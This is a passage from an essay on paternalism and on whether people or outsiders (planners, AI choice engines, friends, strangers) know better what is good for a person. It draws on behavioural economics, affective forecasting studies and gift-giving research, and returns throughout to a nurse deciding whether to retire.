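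The argument about ends is more interesting. In 1979 Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, and people wanted it. The Cosmos Institute argues that the product partly created the want, so data on what people already wanted could not have revealed it. This is a difficulty for any planner who relies on surveys. But Morita was an outsider to his customers' lives, and he was better than they were at predicting what they would enjoy. He learned that he was right because they bought the Walkman when they could have refused.

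The same piece retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother who can't soothe a teething child. She buys a toy from a salesman for five dollars, then sees that it is just marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together in her kitchen. The story is meant to show that having the facts is different from being alert enough to act on them. But the salesman, a stranger, also saw what would help before the mother did.

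Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute address ends directly. They propose that AI intermediaries act for groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much good they do, whereas contracts today usually pay for hours or subscriptions. The Cosmos Institute objects that such a system would have to turn each person's rough idea of a good life into criteria it could check, and that most people would never inspect those criteria. If a hospital paid a firm for every nurse who flourished in retirement, someone would have to define flourishing, and the firm would soon learn to meet that definition whether or not the nurses flourished.

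The economist Lynne Kiesling considers an AI that works for one person rather than for a central authority. On her blog, Knowledge Problem, she summarises a 2026 paper she wrote with the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin. She imagines a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight as prices change. The family wakes to a warm house and a smaller bill, but wonders what the agent did and why. Kiesling thinks such agents don't solve Hayek's problem but move it into the relation between the person and the agent. Some of the family's knowledge becomes settings, some becomes guesses inside the model, and the rest comes out only when they see the result and object that it isn't what they meant.

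This reply concerns ends, because Kiesling holds that people often can't fully state their aims in advance and discover them by seeing outcomes. She also cites simulated markets in which congestion cut welfare by 88 percent once everyone used an agent. The researchers then added a price mechanism, which recovered most of the gains. That result supports Hayek on coordination, but it doesn't show whether the agents had accurate information about what their owners wanted.

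Kiesling's account fits heating well. The family learns by breakfast whether the bedroom was too cold and can change the setting that night. After a few weeks, the agent may have more information about their comfort than they could have written on any form. Marta could use a similar agent for the pension rules and the tax, and unlike the hospital, it would have no interest in paying her less. But it would eventually have to ask how much income she would give up to live next door to her sister. Unlike the family, she would have to answer before seeing any result, and she couldn't reverse her choice if the hospital doesn't take nurses back.

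## What an outsider must know to correct someone's choices

An agent that asked Marta how much income she would give up to live next door to her sister would also have to decide what to do if her answer looked like a mistake. People put off dull forms, expect to be luckier than average, and show what economists call present bias, giving extra weight to whatever comes soonest. Behavioural paternalism holds that these errors are regular enough for a planner to predict, so policy can steer people towards what they would want if they didn't make them. Its best-known measure is signing workers up for a pension automatically. Unlike Mill's Puritans, the planner claims to be serving the person's own ends.

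This requires the planner to know what Marta would choose without her errors, which nobody has ever observed. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) argue that the planner therefore faces Hayek's problem again. A planner may know from experiments that people are prone to present bias, just as a planning board may know the average cost of making steel. Such facts give little information about a particular person or steelworks.

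### Seven things to find out

Rizzo and Whitman list what a planner would have to discover to have a reasonable chance of improving on people's own decisions:

- **True preferences.** The planner must know what people would choose with all the relevant information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect willpower. If someone is patient on some days and impatient on others, the inconsistency doesn't show which attitude is the real one.
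- **The size of the bias.** Too strong a correction pushes people past the right choice and out the other side.
- **People's own corrective habits.** People make resolutions, avoid shops that tempt them, and talk decisions over with family, which tends to reduce errors.
- **Compensating behaviour.** Someone who gives up sugary drinks may eat more of something else. Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that cutting these drinks leads to weight loss.
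- **Effects on self-control.** People who get outside help may stop making an effort themselves and lose the knack. In one study, people who practised self-control for two weeks got better at it even in an unrelated area.
- **Interactions between biases.** Present bias makes people shirk work that pays off later, while overconfidence makes them expect a bigger payoff. The two can cancel out, so curing only one may make the person's choices worse.
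- **Differences between people.** Everything else on the list varies from one person to the next.

Their example of a corrective habit is a person who eats desserts at weekends as part of her diet. A planner who looked at her Saturday shopping would think she was breaking her diet, when she is following it. If the planner discouraged the desserts, the dieter might find the diet unbearable and give it up. The planner would also overestimate her bias, because a test of how she responds to cake doesn't account for her rule of saving desserts for weekends.

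Many people have habits for correcting their own choices that they could explain in a sentence. This knowledge is dispersed, but a planner could get it by asking them. Other knowledge is harder to state, such as a smoker's sense of which friends he can safely drink with. Stricter measures need better knowledge, and a ban of the kind Conly defends leaves no way out for someone the planner has misjudged.

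### One push for a hundred people

Rizzo and Whitman cite a 2020 study by the economists Stango and Zinman on how people differ. In choices about money, 29 percent of the sample showed present bias and 37 percent showed the opposite, future bias. A present-biased person might take $100 today over $110 next month, yet prefer $110 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. A future-biased person is more willing to wait for a larger sum when the smaller one is available today than when it is a year away.

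Suppose the hospital raises the pension contribution of 100 nurses by one percentage point of pay to push them towards patience. The count below assumes that the study's percentages hold for these nurses and that nobody opts out. It also assumes that present-biased nurses save two points too little, future-biased nurses save two points too much, and the rest save the right amount.

| Nurses | Number | Before the push | After the push |
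|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 29 | 2 points too little | 1 point too little |
| Future-biased | 37 | 2 points too much | 3 points too much |
| Neither | 34 | right amount | 1 point too much |

The push moves 29 of the 100 nurses the right way, 37 the wrong way, and 34 off a choice that needed no correction, so 71 end up worse off.

Counting people isn't enough to condemn the policy, because the 29 might gain a great deal. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the distance from the right amount, so that saving three points too much is nine times as bad as saving one point too much. The present-biased nurses then gain 29 × 3 = 87 units, while the others lose 37 × 5 + 34 × 1 = 219. If the present-biased nurses had been saving six points too little instead of two, they would have gained 29 × 11 = 319, and the policy would have done more good than harm. It would break even if they had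 been saving about 4.3 points too little. So to tell whether its push helps, the hospital must know the size of the biases as well as their direction, and decide how to weigh one nurse's gain against another's loss.

The assumption that bias shows up directly in saving is probably the weakest. A nurse can be present-biased in a test about $100 and still save enough, because she set up a standing order years ago. The assumption that everyone responds is doubtful too. Automatic enrolment has large effects, but *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges in general work, after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

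For food, by contrast, 15 percent were present-biased and 7 percent future-biased, so a push towards healthy eating would move about twice as many people the right way as the wrong way, but 78 percent wouldn't have needed it. Stango and Zinman found that biases vary more within age and income groups than between them, so dividing people that way wouldn't help much.

### Learning from people in a better position to choose

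Sunstein accepts that planners know too little to rely on their own view of what people want. In *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021) he proposes that they look at what people choose under five favorable conditions: when irrelevant features of the presentation don't sway them, when they are informed, when they make an active choice instead of accepting a default, when they are free of known biases such as present bias, and when they attend to the whole problem. For the hospital, this would mean studying nurses who understood the pension rules, had to tick one box or the other, and had looked at all their finances.

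In their 2021 response, Rizzo and Whitman object to every question. Workers can reasonably read a default as advice from their employer, even if it looks irrelevant. Well-informed savers tend to be richer, and a pension that suits them may not suit a low-paid porter who needs the money now. Having to tick a box overcomes inertia but leaves the many other biases psychologists have named. Removing only present bias may upset a balance between it and overconfidence. Nobody gives one decision their full attention, and a nurse with a sick child shouldn't give hers to her pension.

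The hospital could partly answer the objection about the porter by comparing well-informed porters with badly informed ones on the same pay. The objection about attention is harder to answer, as Sunstein's own main example shows. When the Obama administration estimated the benefits of its fuel economy rules for cars, 84 percent of them came from money drivers would save on fuel. But drivers were already free to buy economical cars, so these savings justify a rule only if drivers who chose less economical cars were making a mistake.

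The evidence on whether car buyers undervalue fuel savings is mixed. In 2012 two carmakers admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of some models, and buyers turned out to value each extra dollar of fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents. Sunstein takes this as a sign that people neglect the future. But when the economists Allcott and Knittel explained the savings vividly to people and checked that they had understood, the explanation had no significant effect on which cars they bought. Rizzo and Whitman think the obvious explanation is that buyers cared more about legroom or acceleration.

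One can always reply that those buyers were still not attentive enough, but then no result could show that people wanted what they chose. Planners could avoid this by saying in advance what counts as good conditions for choosing and accepting whatever people choose under them. Sunstein's questions would then be a test that could show the planner to be wrong.

### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

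The economist Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, thinks that searching for people's true preferences is a mistake. He argues that calling a choice biased requires a true preference to compare it with, and that this preference must not itself shift with wording or attention. Psychologists have established that people's choices shift in this way, but not that steady preferences lie underneath, and their theories of why choices shift make no use of such preferences. Sugden says that behavioural economists implicitly picture an "inner rational agent" in each person, inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes. Sunstein has called it "psychologically fine" to think that people have preferences before they choose, as quoted by the economist Jason Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*.

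Sugden also denies that Sunstein's project is Hayekian. Hayek's planner fails to understand rational behaviour, whereas in behavioural paternalism the person behaves irrationally and only the planner understands why.

His argument is strong where the supposed error lies in how a person weighs things. If Marta's answer depends on how the hospital words its letter, we can't be sure that any version reveals her real one. Present bias, the favourite example of behavioural paternalists, is a matter of weighing now against later, so his criticism applies to it. The argument is much weaker where a person is wrong about the facts. We can say that the man on Mill's bridge was mistaken without a theory of hidden preferences, and the same is true of a nurse who picks the more expensive of two pension funds that hold the same shares because she hasn't noticed the fee.

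Rizzo and Whitman would be cautious even there. They argue that Sunstein's simple cases of irrationality, such as a man who pays more for one of two identical radios, are simple only because he stipulates that the buyer sees no difference between them. Their objection is fair for radios and cars, where buyers may care about things an economist misses, but less convincing for two funds that hold the same shares.

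### Mistakes that people identify for themselves

The philosopher Barnes (2024), in *Repudiated Preferences*, thinks the debate makes no progress because it treats two questions as one. The first is which of a person's preferences would make her best off if satisfied. The second is which preferences a policy may aim at without being objectionably paternalistic or undermining her autonomy. Economists keep trying to answer the first question in order to answer the second, which Barnes argues is unnecessary.

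Barnes starts from the steps people take to change their own behaviour. A smoker who throws away a packet he has just bought shows that he thinks satisfying his wish for a cigarette won't do him any good. Barnes calls such a wish a repudiated preference. The smoker hasn't shown what he wants instead, and he may take up vaping and regret that too. But a planner can help him move away from the repudiated preference without knowing what he should prefer instead.

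Most American states already let gamblers put their names on a list that bars them from casinos. Barnes imagines forms on which people could ask for reminders about saving or health. She also suggests that a planner could look for signs in people's data. If someone has been reading about how to stop smoking and then searches a map for tobacco shops, the map might display "Are you sure?" She admits that this would be costly and intrusive.

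Under the proposal, a planner needs to know much less. He can rely on the gambler's signature instead of a theory of the gambler's true preferences, and he doesn't have to estimate the size of the gambler's bias. But the difficulties return if he uses data to guess which desires a person repudiates. Someone reading about cigarettes may be worried about her father rather than herself. A system that noticed the dieter's weekday searches for low-calorie recipes would probably ask her every Saturday whether she was sure she wanted dessert, although she never repudiated those desserts. People can also repudiate something harmless, as a girl might if her family taught her that dancing was wicked. Barnes accepts that people will sometimes be wrong and would rather let them find out by trial and error than overrule them.

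Marta hasn't repudiated either of her options, so the approach gives no guidance on whether she should retire. It might still help her with the extra shifts she agrees to on the phone and regrets by evening.

### Choice engines

Sunstein has more recently tried to account for the differences between people by proposing choice engines, tools that use some information about a person to recommend what to choose. He proposed them in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed the idea in *Brave New World* (2024). A buyer might ask for a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds, and the engine would return a short list. A more paternalistic engine would make some options harder to reach, and the most paternalistic would remove them.

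He argues for them by pointing to the failures of uniform policies. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help, who may only feel ashamed. Some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use, though the average person values them. People in one large sample would have paid about a dollar on average to avoid graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A policy that affects the wrong people most is worse than the one in the hospital example, which moved everyone by the same amount.

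Sunstein suggests that employers could enrol each worker in the pension plan most likely to improve her well-being, given everything they know about her. He concedes that finding the best plan may be hard, but says that many plans can at least be ruled out. That seems right, and it is a better argument for choice engines than finding the perfect match, because an engine can rule out a fund with needless fees without knowing what the worker wants the money for.

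His own trials show less than he suggests. In 2024 he told ChatGPT only that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and he thought the eight breeds it listed matched his tastes almost perfectly. But the list, headed by the golden retriever and the Labrador, would please most people who like large dogs, so the match is no evidence that ChatGPT could distinguish his tastes from theirs.

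Sunstein (2026) adds in *Liberal AI* that these engines can respect the freedom that Mill and Hayek defended, because people may ignore the advice. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he says that bans become more attractive when nearly everyone errs, nudges when people differ, and leaving people alone when they differ and are well informed and unbiased. This is sensible advice, but a planner has to know a good deal about people's errors to tell which case it faces.

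Sunstein acknowledges several risks. Citing Rizzo and Whitman, he says that an engine that knows only someone's age and income will repeat the faults of uniform policies. The engine may also be biased, and its makers may want to exploit people. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it supplied ten techniques along with some remarks about ethics. He wants legal safeguards against these risks.

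Koralus asks whom the engine works for. Few people would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they wanted a soft drink, so such an engine makes sense only if somebody else controls it. Personalisation also makes the planner harder to hold to account. If every nurse gets a different letter, the nurses can't compare them and notice that they all favour leaving. That is a serious objection to an engine run by the hospital, but a much weaker one to an adviser Marta hires herself.

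Other objections apply even to a well-meaning engine. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, points out that someone has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. If the engine decides, "what she really wants" becomes the engine's own construction. As she follows its advice, her wishes grow more like its model of her, and she will feel that it understands her better every year. The essay also revives Mill's argument that people develop judgement by choosing, and cites a study in which school students who used ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice exercises but 17 percent worse in an exam without it. An exam has right answers, so the study can't show that people who take advice about cars and pensions get worse at judging what matters to them, but it is some evidence for the worry.

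### What personal data could supply

Personal data would help most with the differences between people. An engine with Marta's records could look at how she has actually saved instead of treating her as 29 percent present-biased. The researchers Calboli and Engelen think AI may help identify individual preferences and choose the kind of nudge that works on each person, but they warn that commercial successes won't simply carry over to public policy. Unlike a shop, which can count sales, a public agency has to know whether people are better off.

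Corrective habits and compensating behaviour also show up in records. A year of receipts would show that the dieter buys desserts only on Saturdays and Sundays, which looks much more like a rule than a lapse, and an engine could check by asking her. If she gave up the desserts, later receipts might show whether she had started buying crisps. Records are worse at showing why someone made a decision. They would show that Marta rang her sister for forty minutes before turning down a shift, but not whether her sister had talked her out of it.

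Data can help measure a bias when a person has a clear aim and often misses it. *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare* calls identifying biases "a clear opportunity" for AI. If a nurse pays a late fee on the same bill every month despite having money in her account, an outsider can safely assume she would rather avoid the fee. But measuring how much she undervalues her old age requires a view of how much she ought to value it.

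It is hard to tell from one person's records how help affects her self-control, because the records don't show how she would have managed without it. To find out, the hospital would have to help some nurses, chosen at random, and compare them with the others over several years. Interactions between biases might matter less than Rizzo and Whitman suppose. To detect which kinds of advice left people better off, an engine would need a measure of being better off, but it wouldn't need to know which biases had cancelled out, just as a doctor doesn't need to know exactly how a drug works.

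More data of the same kind helps least in identifying true preferences, because past choices already contain whatever errors the planner hopes to correct. A model that predicts those choices accurately will predict the errors too. Sunstein's questions can help when many people have faced the same choice under good conditions, as they have with pension funds. Marta's records might show that she nearly always agrees to extra shifts when asked by telephone and swaps them away the next morning, so the hospital could text her instead and let her sleep on it. But the records contain no choice between her pension and her sister, so they don't show which she would put first.

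## How well people know their own good, and when others know better

Marta may not know which she would put first either. That alone is no argument against leaving the decision to her, because the best-judge claim is that she judges her own good better than other people do, not that she is always right. If she misjudges it one time in three and everyone else misjudges it half the time, the claim is true of her. Most of the evidence that people don't know what is good for them comes from studies that compared people's forecasts with what later happened. Far fewer researchers have also asked a friend, a stranger or an official to make the same forecast and checked whose was closer.

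### Forecasting one's own feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings affective forecasting. Timothy Wilson, who ran the jam and poster studies, has done much of the research on it with Daniel Gilbert. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argue that people who wonder whether they will marry or divorce want to know how happy they will be. A hedonist would agree. On other theories of well-being, Marta could be quite wrong about her mood next spring and still be right that living next door to her sister is better for her.

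The main finding is that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but a year after the operation put the improvement at 15. In another study, people in California and the American Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. People imagining life in California think about the weather, while those who live there think mostly about work, dinner and the neighbours. People also get used to changes sooner than they expect.

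Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, trace much of the error to the way researchers word their questions. Researchers typically ask people to predict how happy they will feel "in general" if their candidate loses an election. After the election, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. Three weeks before the American presidential election of 2008, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students how happy they would feel, from 1 to 9, if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3. After Obama's victory, half of the students rated their happiness in general, and the McCain supporters among them were much happier than they had predicted. The other half rated how happy they were about the result, and the McCain supporters in that group were as unhappy as they had predicted.

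Among Obama and McCain supporters together, the students' forecasts correlated 0.30 with their general happiness and 0.89 with their feelings about the result. The higher figure slightly overstates the students' forecasting ability, because an outsider who knew only which candidate each student supported could have predicted much of the difference between the Obama supporters' delight and the McCain supporters' gloom.

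In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who read "in general" said they had taken the question to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When people reported their general mood some time after the event, their forecasts had been too extreme by 0.8 standard deviations, a large error. When they reported their feelings about the event as soon as it happened, the average error was close to zero.

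Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. By their recalculation, people overestimate even their immediate reactions by up to half a standard deviation. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding with a new experiment. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole article and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, a difference that could be due to chance. People who watched a neutral video for two minutes before rating their feelings averaged 2.93.

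So people may have a fair idea of how bad a moment will be and still not foresee how soon they will be thinking about something else. Marta can probably predict how she will feel when she hands in her badge, but she is less likely to be right about how she will feel on ordinary days in the weeks that follow.

Accuracy also depends on how it is measured. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes a 2012 reanalysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling of 16 studies with 1,074 people. People usually misjudged how strongly they would feel, but those who expected to feel worse than others tended to be right. Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic, which could use its clients' forecasts to decide who most needs a counsellor, even though most clients take bad news better than they feared. But the average correlation was only 0.28, so the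 forecasts accounted for about 8 percent of the differences between people. Knowing that she will mind retiring more than another nurse would also doesn't help Marta much, because she has to compare two futures of her own.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, come closer to her problem. Each evening for a week, 209 people in Australia predicted how they would feel the next day, then answered up to nine short surveys on their phones during that day. Participants overestimated their good feelings by about 3 points and their bad feelings by about 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. When someone forecast a day 10 points better than their own average, it turned out 2 or 3 points better. The forecasts tended to be right about whether a day would be better or worse than usual, but missed most of the difference between days. Forecasts for the whole week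 overestimated bad feelings more, by about 16 points.

Each morning in a second study, 69 students and Stanford alumni named the event they were least looking forward to. They overestimated how bad it would make them feel by only 0.16 on a five-point scale. These errors are small, as we would expect if practice and quick feedback help people predict their feelings about ordinary days.

Neither study tested an outsider. More than half of the variation in the Australians' moment-to-moment ratings came from lasting differences between people, so a spouse who knew only a participant's usual mood might also have done quite well.

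*Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) reports that people often misremember how they expected to feel, so they don't notice that their forecasts were wrong and don't learn from them. Marta could avoid this by writing down today what she expects of her first six months at home, though she would have less use for the lesson if she retires only once.

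### Asking a stranger

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) reports the kind of comparison needed to test the best-judge claim. In the study, 25 female students forecast how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 women in all each met one of eight men. Some of the forecasters saw the man's photograph and a profile he had supplied. The others saw only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. After making her forecast, each woman received the other information too, so they all went into the date knowing the same things.

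The stranger's rating halved the gap between the women's forecasts and their experience. Yet even after the date, 75 percent of the women thought the profile and photograph would have given them the better forecast, and 84 percent thought the same would be true of a future date with someone else.

In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and were told it would determine which of three personality types they were assigned. The researchers secretly gave everyone the unflattering type. Students who knew only how another student had felt on receiving that label made errors 63 percent smaller in predicting their own feelings than students who had read descriptions of all three types.

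Both experiments have weaknesses. With 25 forecasts, the size of the effect on the speed dates is very uncertain. Commenters in a LessWrong thread called *Extreme updating* point out that a short profile gives little idea of what five minutes with a man are like. One of them also cites research in which women's opinions of a man moved towards another woman's opinion after they saw it. Every woman in Gilbert's study had read the stranger's rating before her date, so the rating may have influenced her enjoyment as well as predicted it, which would make strangers look better informed than they were.

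Still, there is a good reason why strangers should sometimes win. In a passage that Bownds (2009) reprints on his blog, Gilbert and colleagues say that another person's report does better when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose similar people's ratings of the same experience have a standard deviation of s. If we pick one of them at random to predict another, the typical error (the root mean square) is s√2. If we use the average of n people's ratings, it is

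s × √(1 + 1/n)

Suppose retired nurses rate their first year from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. One retired nurse's rating would miss Marta's eventual rating by about 28 points, and the average of ten would miss it by about 21. If Marta's own forecast would miss by 25, it is more accurate than one nurse's rating but less accurate than the average of ten. But if her errors are unrelated to theirs, a forecast halfway between hers and their average would miss by only about 16. That favours Mill's policy of giving people advice and letting them weigh it, provided they do weigh it.

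Gilbert relies heavily on the claim that people's tastes are alike. In Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy*, he predicts that if two random people ranked every possible human experience, their lists would overlap by 99 percent, since everyone prefers ice cream to gall-bladder surgery. That is probably true, but people ask for advice when two options are close for them, and tastes often differ in those cases. Gilbert himself gives "What's your favorite number?" as an example of a question that a stranger can't help answer.

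People could easily disagree in the same way about retiring next door to a relative who is losing her sight. If half the nurses who had tried it found it a comfort and half found it a second job, their average rating would describe none of them. Marta would do better to ask each nurse why she felt that way, and then consider which of them she resembles.

She might not find that easy to judge, since people can be wrong about their own tastes too. Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited*, asked students what they wanted in a partner before they went speed dating. Their stated ideals did not predict what attracted them in person. That may also be why a profile helped the women in Gilbert's study so little, since they had to compare it with an inaccurate idea of what they liked.

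### When outsiders guess

The strangers who beat the women's own forecasts had been on the date. Outsiders who only imagine someone else's life make the same errors as people imagining their own future, and sometimes worse ones.

Coleman reports a study in which healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and people with chronic conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease rated theirs at 5.9. The healthy people expected the patients' rating to be 3.9. In another study, dialysis patients had an average mood of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, almost the same as healthy people's 0.8. Healthy people thought they would be at −0.4 if they were patients, and the patients thought they would be at 1.2 if they were healthy.

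Some of this contentment may resemble an adaptive preference, one shaped by having few or bad options. But an official who planned kidney care by imagining life on dialysis would badly misjudge how patients feel, and a short conversation with them would correct the mistake.

People don't make full use of such reports, though. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, asked 639 people, mostly students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later. Some read a description of kidney failure and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the condition rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, and a third group received both. People who had only the patients' rating made forecasts closest to it, those who had only the description made forecasts furthest from it, and the forecasts of those who had both fell in between.

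Even people who knew only the rating predicted that they would be less happy than the patients. None of the students fell ill, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat the patients' average as the right answer. Any one student might really have coped worse, but the students can't all have been below average.

Outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is or how much a need matters. Coleman argues that people adapt far less to depression and chronic pain than to physical disability, but that the public expects the reverse. In a study of charity, donors guessed that homeless people would rate needs such as meaning and purpose at 6.8 out of 10, and needs such as food at 8.8. The homeless people rated both at about 8.5. The donors were nearly right about food, which is easy to picture, but underestimated the need for meaning, which the recipients could easily have told them about.

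Coleman describes a result that complicates the earlier suggestion that the hospital let nurses return within a year. Patients whose bowel operation might later be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than patients whose operation was permanent, perhaps because people settle into what they can't change. The patients were not assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences between them may explain the result. But letting nurses return might protect those who had chosen badly and also make it harder for the rest to settle, which hardly any of them would predict about themselves.

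### Feelings people have now

All of these studies measure accuracy against what people later say they feel. Gilbert defends that standard in Lambert's article by saying that people get most questions about happiness wrong but can correctly answer "how happy are you right now?" Two philosophers doubt that people get even that question right.

In "Do We Know How Happy We Are?" (2007), Daniel Haybron, one of the two defenders of pragmatic subjectivism, compares some moods to the noise of a whining refrigerator. People who live with the noise stop noticing it after a while. When the motor cuts out, they notice the silence, and perhaps also a headache they didn't know they had. Haybron thinks people can likewise fail to notice moods such as low-level tension, because these moods have no particular object and rarely change, even though they affect how the whole day feels.

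In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that people often misjudge their current experience even when they attend to it carefully. For example, when his wife tells him he is angry about doing the dishes, he looks inward and sincerely finds no anger, but concludes that she can judge his mood from his face better than he can by introspection. He also borrows a test that uses a playing card. Most people believe that they see a fairly wide area clearly, but if they stare straight ahead and bring the card in slowly from the side, they can't name its suit until it is surprisingly near the centre.

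These are examples and arguments, not measured comparisons. Schwitzgebel's wife could be wrong too, and settling the matter would take evidence beyond their two reports, such as how he slams the cupboard. Haybron's cases are also a limited threat to the best-judge claim, because the person in the kitchen eventually notices the silence. Still, they suggest where a companion might know better. If Marta has been slightly tense on every working day for thirty years, she has little to compare it with, but her sister may have seen how differently she sits at the table in the second week of a holiday.

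People's reports of how they felt can change within hours. When Moeck and colleagues asked their Australian participants in the evening how bad the day had been, the answers averaged 29 out of 100, but the same people's ratings during the day had averaged 24. An adviser who asks a nurse in June how she felt during the winter is relying on a much older memory.

### What friends can see

In "Who Knows What About a Person?" (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personality traits, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them too. She then compared the ratings with the participants' results on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well.

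Vazire thinks people judge their own anxiety better than their friends do because it is hard to see from outside. She thinks friends judge intelligence better because people badly want to be intelligent, which distorts their view of themselves more than their friends' view of them. Averaging several friends' opinions also cancels some of their individual errors, so a single friend would have less of an advantage.

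Levine and colleagues' exam study is a good example of the distortion. Sixty percent of the psychology students they asked expected a grade in the A range, but only 18 percent got one. A lecturer with last year's grades would have forecast the class's results much better. The students had a fair idea of how they would feel about a bad grade, but that is little use for planning a week if they are wrong about whether they will get one.

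People can also know they have a trait and still not take it into account. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) studied anxious attachment, a tendency to worry that the people one loves will leave. Before a relationship began, anxious people predicted about as much happiness as everyone else, but they were less happy than others once they were in it. A friend who had watched two earlier romances go the same way might have predicted better, although Tomlinson and colleagues didn't test friends. Marta's restlessness after her operation is evidence of this kind, and her sister may give it more weight than Marta does.

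### Presents

Choosing a present tests how well one person knows another's tastes. In "The Deadweight Loss of Christmas" (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students what their Christmas presents had probably cost and what they would have paid for them, leaving out sentimental value. In his first survey, the students thought their families and friends had spent an average of $438 on each of them, and valued the presents at $313. He estimated that giving presents destroys between a tenth and a third of their value. Friends and partners chose best, while grandparents, aunts and uncles chose worst. Grandparents were also the most likely to give money instead.

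Other economists soon got the opposite result. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1996) surveyed a different group, who valued their presents at about twice the price. John List and Jason Shogren (1998) ran an auction with real money, in which people named the sums for which they would sell their presents, and found that the presents were worth 21 to 35 percent more to them than they had cost. Part of that value was sentimental. Sentimental value matters to whether a present is good for someone, but it is little evidence of whether the giver knew the recipient's tastes, since people can treasure a badly chosen present because of who gave it.

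Comparing a present's value with its price is also the wrong test of the best-judge claim, since people buy themselves things that disappoint them. Waldfogel corrected this in 2005 by asking people about their own purchases as well. Per dollar spent, they valued these 10 to 18 percent more than what others had given them. This is the fairest of the four comparisons, and it favors people's own choices, but not by much. Relatives who have to say what an unconscious patient would want face a much harder task than judging whether someone would like a scarf.

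The simplest way to learn what someone wants is to ask. Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn (2011) found that people appreciated presents they had requested more than unrequested ones, while givers expected them to appreciate both equally. Givers seem to overrate their own insight, much as the women on speed dates did.

### Who does best at what

The table groups the evidence by kind of knowledge. Marta's question about retirement falls mainly under two of these kinds, the effect of a change on ordinary days and new experiences on which tastes differ.

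| Kind of knowledge | Who does best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event will feel good or bad | Nearly everyone does well | Coleman's review |
| How strong the feeling will be at the time | The person does fairly well, and nobody has properly tested outsiders | Levine and colleagues, though Wilson and Gilbert dispute it |
| What a change will do to ordinary days later on | People who have lived through it | Studies of dialysis and chronic illness |
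| Enjoying something new on which tastes agree | Strangers who have just tried it | Gilbert and colleagues, with few participants |
| Enjoying something new on which tastes differ | Nobody does well | Reasoning from how much people vary, with no direct test |
| Definite feelings now | The person | Little to compare it with, because researchers use the person's report as the standard |
| Constant background moods | Nobody is reliable, though a close companion may sometimes notice more | Haybron's and Schwitzgebel's examples |
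| One's own anxiety | The person | Vazire |
| One's own intellect | Friends | Vazire |
| Which everyday goods one will like | The person, by a small margin | Waldfogel's 2005 comparison |
| How much one's various needs matter | The person, when somebody asks | Donors and homeless people |

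## Well-being as defined by poor communities themselves

The donors underestimated homeless people's need for meaning, and governments and aid agencies make the same kind of guess about whole countries. Their planners choose what to count before they meet anyone who is poor. To decide who is poor, an agency usually estimates a household's income, or its consumption (what it buys plus what it grows and eats), and compares that with a line such as $2 per person a day. Since 2018 the World Bank (2024) has also published a measure that covers schooling, health, nutrition and basic infrastructure.

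Other researchers have gone to villages and asked residents what makes a life there good or bad. Some worked where economists had already measured income, so their research tests the claim that knowledge of well-being is local. If residents keep naming things that the planners left out, the planners were missing something about what makes the residents' lives go well.

### Ranking a village with cards

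The commonest method is wealth ranking. Guijt (1992), in *A user's note*, recommends it for learning how richer and poorer households in an area differ and by what local standards. A typical exercise runs like this:

1. The facilitator and some residents agree on what counts as a household and on the local words for doing well and badly.
2. The facilitator writes the name of each household on a card.
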